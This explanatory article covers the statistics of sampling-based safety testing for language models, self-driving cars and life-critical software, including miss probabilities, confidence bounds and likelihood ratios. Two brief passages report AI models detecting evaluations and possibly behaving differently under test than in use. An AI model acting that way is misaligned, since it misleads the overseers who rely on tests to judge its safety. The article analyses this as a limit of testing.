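# How a fixed test budget determines the chance of missing the worst failures in sampling-based safety testing

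## Test budgets, severity and what counts as a miss

Sampling-based safety testing means running a system on a limited number of cases and checking the results for severe failures. AI developers test language models this way before release, and engineers do the same with self-driving cars and aircraft software in simulation. The method works on almost any system that takes an input and returns an output. But a rare enough failure will probably not turn up in the sample, so the testers will see only good results even if the failure is there. The chance of missing it depends on how rare it is, how many cases the testers can run and how they choose them.

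### Why testers sample

The alternative to sampling is formal verification, which represents a system as a mathematical model and proves that no permitted input leads to a failure. But it has to account for every possible execution, and Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain that this scales badly. Engineers can verify some properties of a small neural network from its weights, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large. When a system is too large to verify, testers treat it as a black box and observe only its inputs and outputs.

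Testing every possible prompt is infeasible. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. In the worst case, a verifier with only black-box access must query a number of prompts proportional to the total number of possible prompts.

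*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt passes a fixed automatic check. The program explores the most probable replies first and tracks how much probability remains unresolved. The researchers ran it on models with public weights and 4 to 70 billion parameters. The guarantee covers only one prompt at a time. For prompts in general, the researchers sample prompts and get a confidence interval rather than guaranteed bounds.

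The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a network's internal structure, without finding an input that causes one. In the group's experiments, this approach had not outperformed methods that sample from a biased distribution and correct for the bias. Sampling remains the method used in practice for large models.

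### The terms

The table gives the basic vocabulary, with invented examples for a chat model and a simulated car.

| Term | Meaning | Chat model | Simulated car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test case (x) | One complete trial | A conversation up to the user's latest message, plus the random draw that fixes the reply | An opening traffic scene, plus everything the other road users and the sensors do during the drive |
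| Use distribution (P) | The mix of cases in real use | What users actually type | The trips the car will make in service |
| Sampler (Q) | The distribution that supplies the test cases | Prompts that a team writes to provoke bad replies | Scenes in which pedestrians step out more often than on real roads |
| Severity, s(x) | A number for how bad the outcome is | A harm score from 0 to 1 | Speed at impact, or zero if there is no collision |
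| Threshold (t) | The severity above which an outcome counts as a failure | 0.5 | 30 km/h |
| Failure set (F) | All cases with s(x) > t | Every case whose reply scores above 0.5 | Every drive with an impact faster than 30 km/h |
| Failure rate, p = P(F) | How often use produces a failure | One message in a million | One trip in a million |
| Hit rate, q = Q(F) | How often a test produces a failure | One provoking prompt in 500 | One staged scene in 200 |
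| Test budget (n) | The number of runs the testers can afford | 10,000 replies | 10,000 drives |
| Clean run | A finished set of tests with no observed failure | No reply out of 10,000 scores above 0.5 | No drive out of 10,000 ends in a fast impact |
| Miss | The tests contain no case from F, although p > 0 | Users will get harmful replies, but the tests drew none | The car will have fast impacts, but the tests drew none |

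A case has to include the random draw because chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a harmless reply one time and a harmful one the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for some prompts, harmful replies appeared only after 10,000 or more attempts. In a simulated drive, the randomness is spread over time, so a case has to include the whole sequence of disturbances from the environment, not just the opening scene.

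Testers need to choose a severity scale carefully. Angell and colleagues use a judge, a learned model that scores each reply 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They count scores above 0.5, meaning 0.75 and 1, as harmful. For vehicles, Corso and colleagues report that a common choice is miss distance, the closest approach between two vehicles or between a vehicle and a person. Smaller distances are worse, so testers have to flip the sign to turn miss distance into a severity. Miss distance ranks near-accidents well, but it is zero in every crash, so testers who care about the difference between a scrape and a fatal collision need another scale, such as speed at impact.

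The severity scale can measure things other than injury or offense. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply theirs to replies that consume excessive computing resources. They also build an explicit distribution over prompts before estimating anything, because a probability of failure has no definite value until someone specifies which prompts it covers.

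The value of p therefore depends on how it is measured as well as on the system. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point about harm rates, which change with the scoring rule, the sampling protocol and the way testers try to provoke the model, even when the model stays the same. The rate is higher if a stricter judge flags borderline replies or if failures are counted over a larger unit. If conversations run to ten messages, a failure rate of one in a million per message is roughly one in 100,000 per conversation, so a rate reported without its unit could be off by a factor of ten.

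A run can also be clean without being a miss. Testers may see no failure because it never occurs in use, because it does occur but the tests happened to draw no failing case, or because they drew one and nobody recognized it. Only the second case is a miss in the table's sense. The third is a labeling error, and a larger sample is a poor way to fix it.

### Thousands of tests, billions of uses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets for language models typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* estimates that ChatGPT alone received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or 29,000 a second, from more than 700 million weekly users. Use has probably grown since. OpenAI's figure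 for July 2026 was more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

If a failure occurs once in a million uses (p) and a team draws 10,000 test cases (n) from the use distribution, the chance that every test misses the failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 99%. At the same rate, a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures, and ChatGPT received a billion messages in under ten hours at its mid-2025 volume. The team's test budget equals about a third of a second of that traffic. Angell and colleagues calculate that even in a service with a million queries a day, the failure would occur once a day on average.

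Larger test budgets can reveal rarer failures, but even very large ones can miss the rarest. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. The study analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, far more than an ordinary evaluation set. Yet OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A one-in-a-million failure is five times rarer than that. OpenAI adds that a million-sample run is unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations; the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

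Models in service receive more inputs than testers give them, and *PosteriorBench* (2026) notes that those inputs are also more varied. Some of the failures may therefore occur in kinds of conversation that no test contained.

### Three questions that one test run cannot answer together

People tend to use a single test run to determine whether any severe failure exists, how often severe failures occur, and how bad the worst one is. Each question requires a different quantity, and a result that answers one may provide little information about the others.

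Whether a failure exists is the easiest question to settle when the answer is yes, because one failing case proves it. Corso and colleagues call the search for such a case falsification. A test run that finds no failures does not prove that none exist. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue similarly that tests for dangerous capabilities give a lower bound on what a model can do, not an upper bound. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software vulnerabilities on a security benchmark. With better supporting tools, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt each and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

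Asking whether a car can fail at all is nearly useless, because no car can avoid every possible accident. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation* (2020) therefore looks for the most likely failures rather than any failure. When a test run finds no failures, the useful number is the miss probability, which is the chance that the run would miss a failure that occurs at a stated rate.

When a test finds no failures, the observed failure rate is zero, which is not a believable estimate of the true rate, p, for a system that will run a billion times. Testers should instead report an upper confidence bound, calculated by a method that gives a bound at or above p in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%.

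Even an exact p doesn't show how failures are spread across prompts. Suppose that in one chat model a single prompt in a million fails every time, and that in another every prompt fails one time in a million. Both have a failure rate of one in a million, and over a million uses both have about a 63% chance of at least one failure. Jones and colleagues call that chance the aggregate risk. They distinguish it from behavior frequency, the share of prompts that produce the behavior with more than some chosen probability. With that probability set at one half, the behavior frequency is one in a million for the first model and zero for the second. Developers could fix the single bad prompt with a filter, but not a fault spread across every prompt.

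The severity of the worst failure depends on how far outcomes go beyond the threshold, which p doesn't measure. Two cars might each have one impact above 30 km/h per million trips, but one car's impacts might never exceed 35 km/h while the other sometimes hits people at 100 km/h. The worst outcome in 10,000 tests will also usually be milder than the worst in a billion uses, because a larger sample is more likely to include rare, severe outcomes. The relevant quantity is therefore an extreme quantile of severity, such as the level exceeded once in a billion uses. Testers can estimate it only by extrapolating from milder outcomes.

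Two related ideas are easy to confuse with this one. Corso and colleagues treat the search for the most likely failure as a separate task, and the most likely failure may be among the mildest. Jones and colleagues use small samples to forecast the "worst-query risk" in much larger ones. They define this risk as the highest probability with which any one prompt produces a given behavior, so it doesn't measure how much harm follows.

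### What the simplest calculation assumes

The 99% figure for the one-in-a-million failure assumes that tests are independent draws, that the sampler matches the use distribution (Q = P), and that every result gets the correct severity label. All three assumptions are questionable in real test programs.

Tests are independent if, once p is fixed, the outcome of one does not help predict the outcome of another. Ten replies to the same prompt are not independent, nor are a thousand simulated drives through the same junction, because such tests tend to pass or fail together. Ten thousand of them can provide only as much information as far fewer independent tests. Kaur considers a worse case, in which a model infers that it is being tested and adopts one strategy for the whole evaluation. Every result then depends on that one choice, so running more tests cannot raise the total evidence above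 a certain limit.

Jones and colleagues assume Q = P for their forecasts, but note that even data from a beta test would not capture changes in use over time. Most developers deliberately choose a Q that differs from P. Williams and colleagues describe the usual test prompts as "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs", which developers choose because they are likely to provoke failures. Sampling this way can raise the hit rate far above p, but it can also exclude some failures entirely, and no budget is large enough to find those. When a learned severity model picks the tests, these gaps occur wherever that model is wrong.

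Language models may behave differently when they detect a test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 classified conversations from traditional evaluations as tests almost 100% of the time, compared with 5.4% for real traffic. A model that detects a test does not necessarily behave better in it, but if it does, its failure rate under test will understate its failure rate in use.

A larger test budget helps least when the assumption about labels is wrong. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), automated and human labels agreed on 80% of replies, and the automated judge caught 76% of the failures that people had marked. With a judge like that, the rate at which tests reveal a failure falls from p to 0.76p, so testers need about a third more tests for the same chance of noticing one. This correction assumes that the judge recognizes rare, severe failures as well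 as the ordinary ones on which the researchers measured it. If the judge can't recognize one kind of failure at all, testers won't detect that failure however many times it appears in their samples.

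## How the number of independent tests fixes the chance of a miss

Suppose for now that tests are independent, that Q = P (plain sampling) and that every label is correct. The chance of a miss then depends only on p and n.

### The miss formula

One test lands in the failure set with probability p, so it misses with probability 1 − p. Because the tests are independent, their probabilities of missing multiply. Two tests both miss with probability (1 − p)², and n tests all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 250 tests, the chance that every test misses is 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%.

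There is a simpler approximation. The natural logarithm of 1 − p equals −p − p²/2 − p³/3 and so on, and when p is small only the first term matters. Multiplying by n and undoing the logarithm gives

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−np),

where exp(−np) means the constant e ≈ 2.718 raised to the power −np. In the example, exp(−2.5) is 8.2%, very close to the exact answer. The approximation always comes out slightly too high, because the terms it leaves out are all negative.

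A run of n independent tests, each with failure probability p, contains np failures on average. A hundred tests for a 1% failure and a million tests for a one-in-a-million failure both have np = 1 and a miss probability of about 37%. A thousand tests are therefore not enough to be confident of finding a one-in-a-thousand failure, because np is again 1.

Kaur calls (1 − p)ⁿ the probability of false certification, since a developer might certify a model as safe after a clean run, and calculates it for a range of failure rates and budgets:

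| Failure rate (p) | n = 250 | n = 520 | n = 2,100 | n = 5,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 60.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The zeros are rounded. With 10,000 tests, for example, the chance of missing a one-in-a-thousand failure is about 1 in 22,000.

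The miss probability falls from 95% to 5% as np rises from about 0.05 to 3, a factor of about sixty. A budget that catches one failure 95% of the time would therefore miss a failure sixty times rarer 95% of the time. The formula gives the chance of missing every failure in the set. If the set contains several failure modes, the chance of missing at least one of them is higher.

### Choosing a budget

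Testers planning a run usually start from the miss probability they can tolerate, d, and want to know how many tests they need. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to d and solving for n gives

n = ln d / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln d / p,

rounded up to a whole test. For a 5% chance of a miss, Kaur gets 299 tests at a failure rate of 1%, 2,995 at 0.1%, 29,956 at 0.01% and 299,572 at 0.001%.

The number of tests needed grows fairly slowly as the miss probability d falls. A team needs about 0.7/p tests for a 50% chance of missing the failure, 3/p for 5%, 4.6/p for 1% and 6.9/p for 0.1%. Cutting the miss probability from 5% to 0.1% therefore multiplies the budget by only 2.3, whereas looking for a failure ten times rarer multiplies it by ten.

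If the budget is fixed, the same equation gives the rarest failure that the tests would probably catch:

p = 1 − d^(1/n) ≈ −ln d / n.

With 10,000 tests, a team has a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 3,300 uses and a 50% chance of catching one that occurs once in 14,400. The team is more likely to miss than catch any failure rarer than that.

Software engineers call their version of the use distribution the operational profile. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2024) explains that drawing tests from this profile lets engineers reach probabilistic conclusions about reliability in service. The paper's own formula gives a number of random tests after which further tests are unlikely to run any part of the program that earlier tests did not reach. That is a useful place to stop exploring, but it doesn't bound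 the failure rate, because a line of code can run correctly many times and still fail on a rare input.

### The rule of three

After a clean run, testers know n but not p. A high failure rate would have made a clean run unlikely, so they can look for the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance. That rate is the 95% upper confidence bound:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on how to interpret medical studies that report no adverse events. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for samples larger than 30. A surgeon who has done an operation 100 times without a disaster can conclude only that the risk is below about 3%. At 30 operations the rule gives 10% and the exact formula 9.5%.

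Testers can use the same calculation to plan a test budget and to bound the failure rate after a run with no failures. They need 299 tests for a 5% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 1% of tests. If 299 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, with 95% confidence.

The 95% describes the method, not the particular system, so a clean run doesn't make it 95% probable that p is below 3/n. Testers would also need a prior, a probability distribution for p from before the tests, to make that claim.

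Even a correct bound can allow a lot of harm. If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, a rate just under that bound would produce about 750,000 failures a day. To be 95% confident that a system will average less than one failure over its next N uses, a developer would have to show that the failure rate is below 1/N. Under plain sampling, that takes about 3N tests with no failures, or three times as many tests as uses.

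### When the tests find one or two failures

The usual margin of error uses a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when failures are rare. If the tests find no failures, it gives an interval of zero width, as if testers knew the failure rate to be exactly zero. The Clopper-Pearson method, from 1934, avoids this by using the binomial distribution directly, which gives the probability of each number of failures in n independent tests.

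If testers see k failures, the upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have had a 5% chance. For k = 0, that is the clean-run formula above. For k = 1, the equation has a second term, for the n ways that exactly one test could fail:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

For k = 2 there is a third term, and so on. Solving these equations numerically gives:

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound, roughly | Bound after 520 tests | Tests needed to show p is at most 0.1% |
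|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.57% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.91% | 4,742 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 1.2% | 6,294 |

Seeing one failure instead of none raises the bound by nearly 60%, so a team that sees one in a long run can still report a fairly low bound. But the team has to decide beforehand how many failures it will accept. For example, a team might plan 2,995 tests, see one failure and extend the run to 4,742 in the hope of seeing no more. If the true failure rate is just above 0.1%, this team will wrongly conclude that the rate is at most 0.1% about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it gave itself two chances to pass. If developers repair the fault that caused the failure, the count has to start again, because the earlier tests were of a different system.

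The method also gives a lower bound. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 described a test in which 4 of 328 held-out prompts (1.2%) drew a reply that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. The top of that interval is about two and a half times the observed share.

A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When n tests find no failures, its upper limit on the failure rate is about 3.7/n, compared with about 3/n for a one-sided 95% limit. After 520 tests, these limits are 0.71% and 0.57%. Both are called "95%" limits, so testers should say which one they are using.

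### Eight benchmark suites

Kaur used these formulas to audit eight public suites of test prompts for language models. Kaur assumed the same harm rates for every suite, based on published estimates, and used the number of prompts in each suite to calculate what that suite could detect at those rates. The audit did not measure how often any model fails.

At an assumed harm rate of 1%, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the miss probability below 5%, and all eight suites except XSTest (250 prompts) have at least that many. At a rate of 0.1%, none of them has enough. StrongREJECT (313 prompts) would miss the failure 73.1% of the time, and AdvBench (520 prompts) would miss it 59.4% of the time. The largest suite, a 2,100-question part of SafetyBench, would miss it 12.2% of the time.

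The suites do worse when developers want to compare two models. Kaur finds that they would need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. That is twelve times as many as they would need to bound the rate at 1%. At the sizes of the eight suites, the chance of finding a significant difference ranges from 15% to 59%.

The general conclusion that these suites are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare ones depends only on their sizes. The figures for individual suites deserve less weight. XSTest measures how often a model needlessly refuses safe prompts, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so a perfect score on either would not bound how often a model writes something harmful. AdvBench does try to draw out harmful replies, but its prompts are attacks, so a run with no harmful replies bounds the hit rate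 q on similar prompts, not the failure rate p in ordinary use. Many benchmark prompts are also variations on a few templates, so they are not independent tests.

Kaur recommends that developers publish the upper bound along with the result. If a model gave no harmful replies on AdvBench, its developer would also report that the harm rate on such prompts is at most one in 174, which is much less reassuring than the result alone.

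### Life-critical software

Under plain sampling, testers need np to reach about 3 to catch a failure with 95% probability, however rare the failure is, so the budget grows as 1/p. If a test costs one cent, catching a one-in-a-million failure costs $30,000 and catching a one-in-a-billion failure costs $30 million, not counting the cost of checking the results. Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did.

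In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered programs such as flight controllers, which read new inputs many times a second. If such a program handles K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, the probability that it fails at least once in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). This is one minus the miss formula, with Kt in place of n.

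Requirements for such systems typically allowed a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. At 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, the average time to the first failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that test budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement would take even longer, because the test would have to run without a failure for three times the average time to the first failure.

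Butler and Finelli then examined two ways around the problem. The first is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the 10⁻⁹ requirement after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug is rarer than the last and so takes longer to find. Even if the extrapolation is right, finding the 23rd bug at ten inputs a second would take about 340,000 years.

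The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote, so that the system fails only when at least two versions are wrong at once. If each version fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers may find the same parts of a problem hard and make mistakes on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

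Testers would therefore have to measure how often versions fail together, and that rate is itself extremely small. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent. By the miss formula, a hundred years of testing would have a 92% chance of revealing no joint failure.

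As an exception, Butler and Finelli found that a system needs far less test time if it receives few inputs in service and engineers can test it quickly. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure at the 10⁻⁹ level falls to 1.3 years. They doubted that this would help with real-time systems, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input. Language models fit this exception better in one respect, since developers can run many identical copies in parallel. But the models also receive billions of inputs a day, which lowers the required failure rate per input.

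Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a weaker reliability requirement or stop trying to demonstrate reliability by experiment, and they liked neither choice. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise found that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

### Miles for self-driving cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They treated each mile as an independent test. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that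 distance.

More frequent events require far fewer test miles. By the same formula, matching the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles takes 3.9 million miles without an injury, and matching the rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles takes 1.6 million miles without a crash. The hundred cars could cover these distances in about two months and one month, respectively. Accepting 50% confidence, a level that the car industry sometimes uses for components, lowers the requirement for deaths only to about 64 million miles.

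All these figures are minimums because they assume that no failures occur during testing. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that to estimate the death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to cause about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means driving 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety before release by test-driving alone.

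Waymo, the driverless taxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's minimum for deaths. But their calculation requires a run with no deaths, and Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. The calculation also assumes that the system doesn't change during the run. If the software changed, several versions drove those miles, not just the current one.

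The combined category of deaths and serious injuries does allow a strong conclusion. Waymo reports 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. With three crashes, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about 7.75 divided by the number of miles, or 0.029 crashes per million miles. The human benchmark is 0.21, about seven times as high. Waymo could show this with far fewer than 11 billion miles because these crashes are more common than deaths and the difference is much larger than 20%. But Waymo needed a large fleet already carrying passengers to collect this data, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could show before release.

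## What a run with no failures is evidence for

Suppose a chat model passes 2,995 independent tests without a failure. Three statements about this result are easy to confuse:

- If the model failed once in 1,000 uses, it would have had a 5% chance of passing every test.
- The failure rate is at most 0.1%, according to a method that gives a correct upper bound in 95% of repeated runs.
- There is a 95% chance that the model fails no more than once in 1,000 uses.

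A miss probability, a confidence bound and a probability that the model is safe are different quantities. Only the last depends on the testers' prior, and the prior can change it a lot.

Suppose a developer makes 1,000 models, of which 900 are faulty and fail once in 1,000 uses, and 100 are sound and never fail. All 100 sound models pass the 2,995 tests, and so do about 45 (5%) of the faulty ones, so a model that passes has a 31% chance of being faulty. If a more careful developer makes 100 faulty models and 900 sound ones, about 5 of the faulty models pass, and a model that passes has only a 0.6% chance of being faulty. The miss probability and the confidence bound are the same for both developers.

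The word "confidence" adds to the confusion because safety engineers often use it to mean a degree of belief. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, distinguish how safe a system is from how sure its assessors are, and treat 95% confidence as an expectation of being wrong one time in twenty. Reading a 95% confidence bound as a degree of belief implicitly assumes a prior.

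### How far a clean run can shift the odds

In the example, the clean run multiplied the odds that a model was faulty by 0.05. For the first developer, those odds fell from 9:1 to 0.45:1. The multiplier is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a clean run if the model is unsafe divided by the chance if it is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the run is no evidence either way, and a ratio near zero means it is strong evidence of safety.

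If acceptable models never fail, the likelihood ratio of a clean run is simply the miss probability. But a model that developers would accept may also fail occasionally. Kaur therefore compares an unsafe failure rate, p₁, with a lower, acceptable one, p₀:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

In a test of 520 prompts, a model with an unsafe failure rate of 0.1% has a 59.4% chance of producing no failures, while a model with an acceptable rate of 0.05% has a 77.1% chance. The ratio of the first chance to the second is 0.77. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before the test would, after seeing no failures, lower the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 44%.

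Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the most that any single result could shift the odds for a given budget. A clean run is the best result a model can get, so with 520 prompts and these two rates, no result can lower the odds of danger to less than 0.77 times their earlier value. Scoring the same replies again or combining the scores differently can't lower the odds further.

To find the budget that would shift the odds by a chosen factor, τ, set the ratio equal to τ and solve for n:

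n ≈ −ln τ / (p₁ − p₀).

When the acceptable rate is half the unsafe one, Kaur gets these numbers of clean tests:

| Reduction in the odds of danger | p₁ = 1 in 100 | p₁ = 1 in 1,000 | p₁ = 1 in 10,000 | p₁ = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| To a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| To a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If testers can run only 100,000 tests, a run with no failures can't halve the odds when the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For dangers rarer than that, Kaur recommends that developers look for other kinds of evidence rather than build larger benchmarks. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is that rare, because nobody has good measurements of the rates.

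The factor τ comes from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying an acceptable one. Releasing the model is worthwhile if the odds of danger after testing are at most 1/L, so

τ = 1 / (L × prior odds).

Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. Then τ is 0.01, and the model must pass 9,204 tests if the unsafe rate is 0.1%. If the regulator starts from odds of 1 to 10, τ is 0.1 and 4,602 tests are enough. At odds of 1 to 100, τ is 1 and the rule requires no tests. A developer that sets its own prior can therefore choose how much testing it must do.

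### What depends on the choice of two rates

Kaur's calculation assumes that tests are independent, which benchmark prompts often are not, and that the failure rate has one of only two values. The second assumption matters at least as much as the first. If the acceptable rate is 0.05%, 520 prompts with no failures give a likelihood ratio of 0.77 for an unsafe rate of 0.1%, but 0.007 for an unsafe rate of 1%. The same run is therefore almost no evidence against the lower unsafe rate and very strong evidence against the higher one, so a likelihood ratio means little unless testers report both the acceptable and unsafe rates.

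A related problem is that the cost rule counts the harm from releasing an unsafe model but none from releasing an acceptable one. If the acceptable model fails half as often as the unsafe one, and each failure does the same harm, releasing it does half as much harm.

Kaur also reports that when comparing failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with a single harmful reply. Both results favor the lower rate, since a model would be expected to give about five harmful replies at 1% and two or three at 0.5%. At rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a single harmful reply favors the higher rate, multiplying its odds by 1.54, and is stronger evidence than a clean run.

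### Tests that separate safe systems from unsafe ones

Testers can get more evidence from the same budget by using a procedure that is better at provoking failures. Let q₁ be its hit rate against an unsafe system and q₀ its hit rate against an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio after n clean tests becomes

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

Kaur imagines a team of attackers whose campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign against a model fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. With ordinary prompts that have a 0.1% failure rate, it would take about 4,400 tests without a failure to lower the odds as much.

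The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign also depends on how often the campaign succeeds against acceptable models. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, one failure lowers the odds that a model is unsafe only to two thirds of their previous value, and five failures lower them to about an eighth. If the two rates are equal, a failed campaign is no evidence at all. Developers who report only the success rate against unsafe models leave out the rate for acceptable models, which readers also need to interpret a failure.

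The essay *dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes tests of whether an AI system could help someone make a biological weapon. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. If 99% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones pass, failing cuts the odds that a model is dangerous to a fortieth of what they were, while passing raises them by only 65%. An easy test can therefore be useful as long as models fail it.

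To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a system they know to be unsafe. Without one, a clean run may mean only that the procedure can't provoke failures in any system. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

The control needs enough trials too. If a procedure catches the reference model in ten out of ten independent attempts, the 95% lower bound on q₁ is only 74%, although the point estimate is 100%. If q₁ is 74%, one clean result on a new model lowers the odds that it is dangerous to about a quarter of their previous value, even if the procedure never catches acceptable models. If q₁ were 100%, the same result would seem to prove the model safe.

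q₀ is harder to estimate because testers would need a model they already know to be acceptable. If they can't find one, they can assume a high q₀, which makes the clean run weaker evidence. The reference model may also be easier to catch than the new one, and running more trials on it would not correct for that difference.

### How many clean uses to expect next

Instead of choosing two failure rates, testers can spread their prior over every rate from 0 to 1. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats all those rates as equally likely. Averaged over that prior, the chance that n tests are all clean is 1/(n + 1), and the chance that n tests and m further uses are all clean is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second chance by the first gives the probability of m clean uses after n clean tests:

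(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

If m equals n, this probability is just over one half. For example, a system that has passed 10,000 tests without a failure has about an even chance of getting through its next 10,000 uses without one. For a 95% chance, the team would need about 19 times as many clean tests as future uses.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same thing for running time, using a slightly different prior that is also meant to represent ignorance. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of going t more hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). An engineer who wants an even chance of another billion hours without a failure must therefore first observe that many failure-free hours.

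A uniform prior on the failure rate is pessimistic, though it looks neutral. It assigns a 50% probability to the system failing more than half the time, which is absurd for almost any finished product, and only a 1 in 10,000 probability to a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Developers usually have good reason to use a more optimistic prior, but the conclusion then depends on how good their reasons are.

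An assessor can state only part of a prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 80% sure that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 and specifies nothing else. The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, takes the least favorable result from all the priors that fit this statement.

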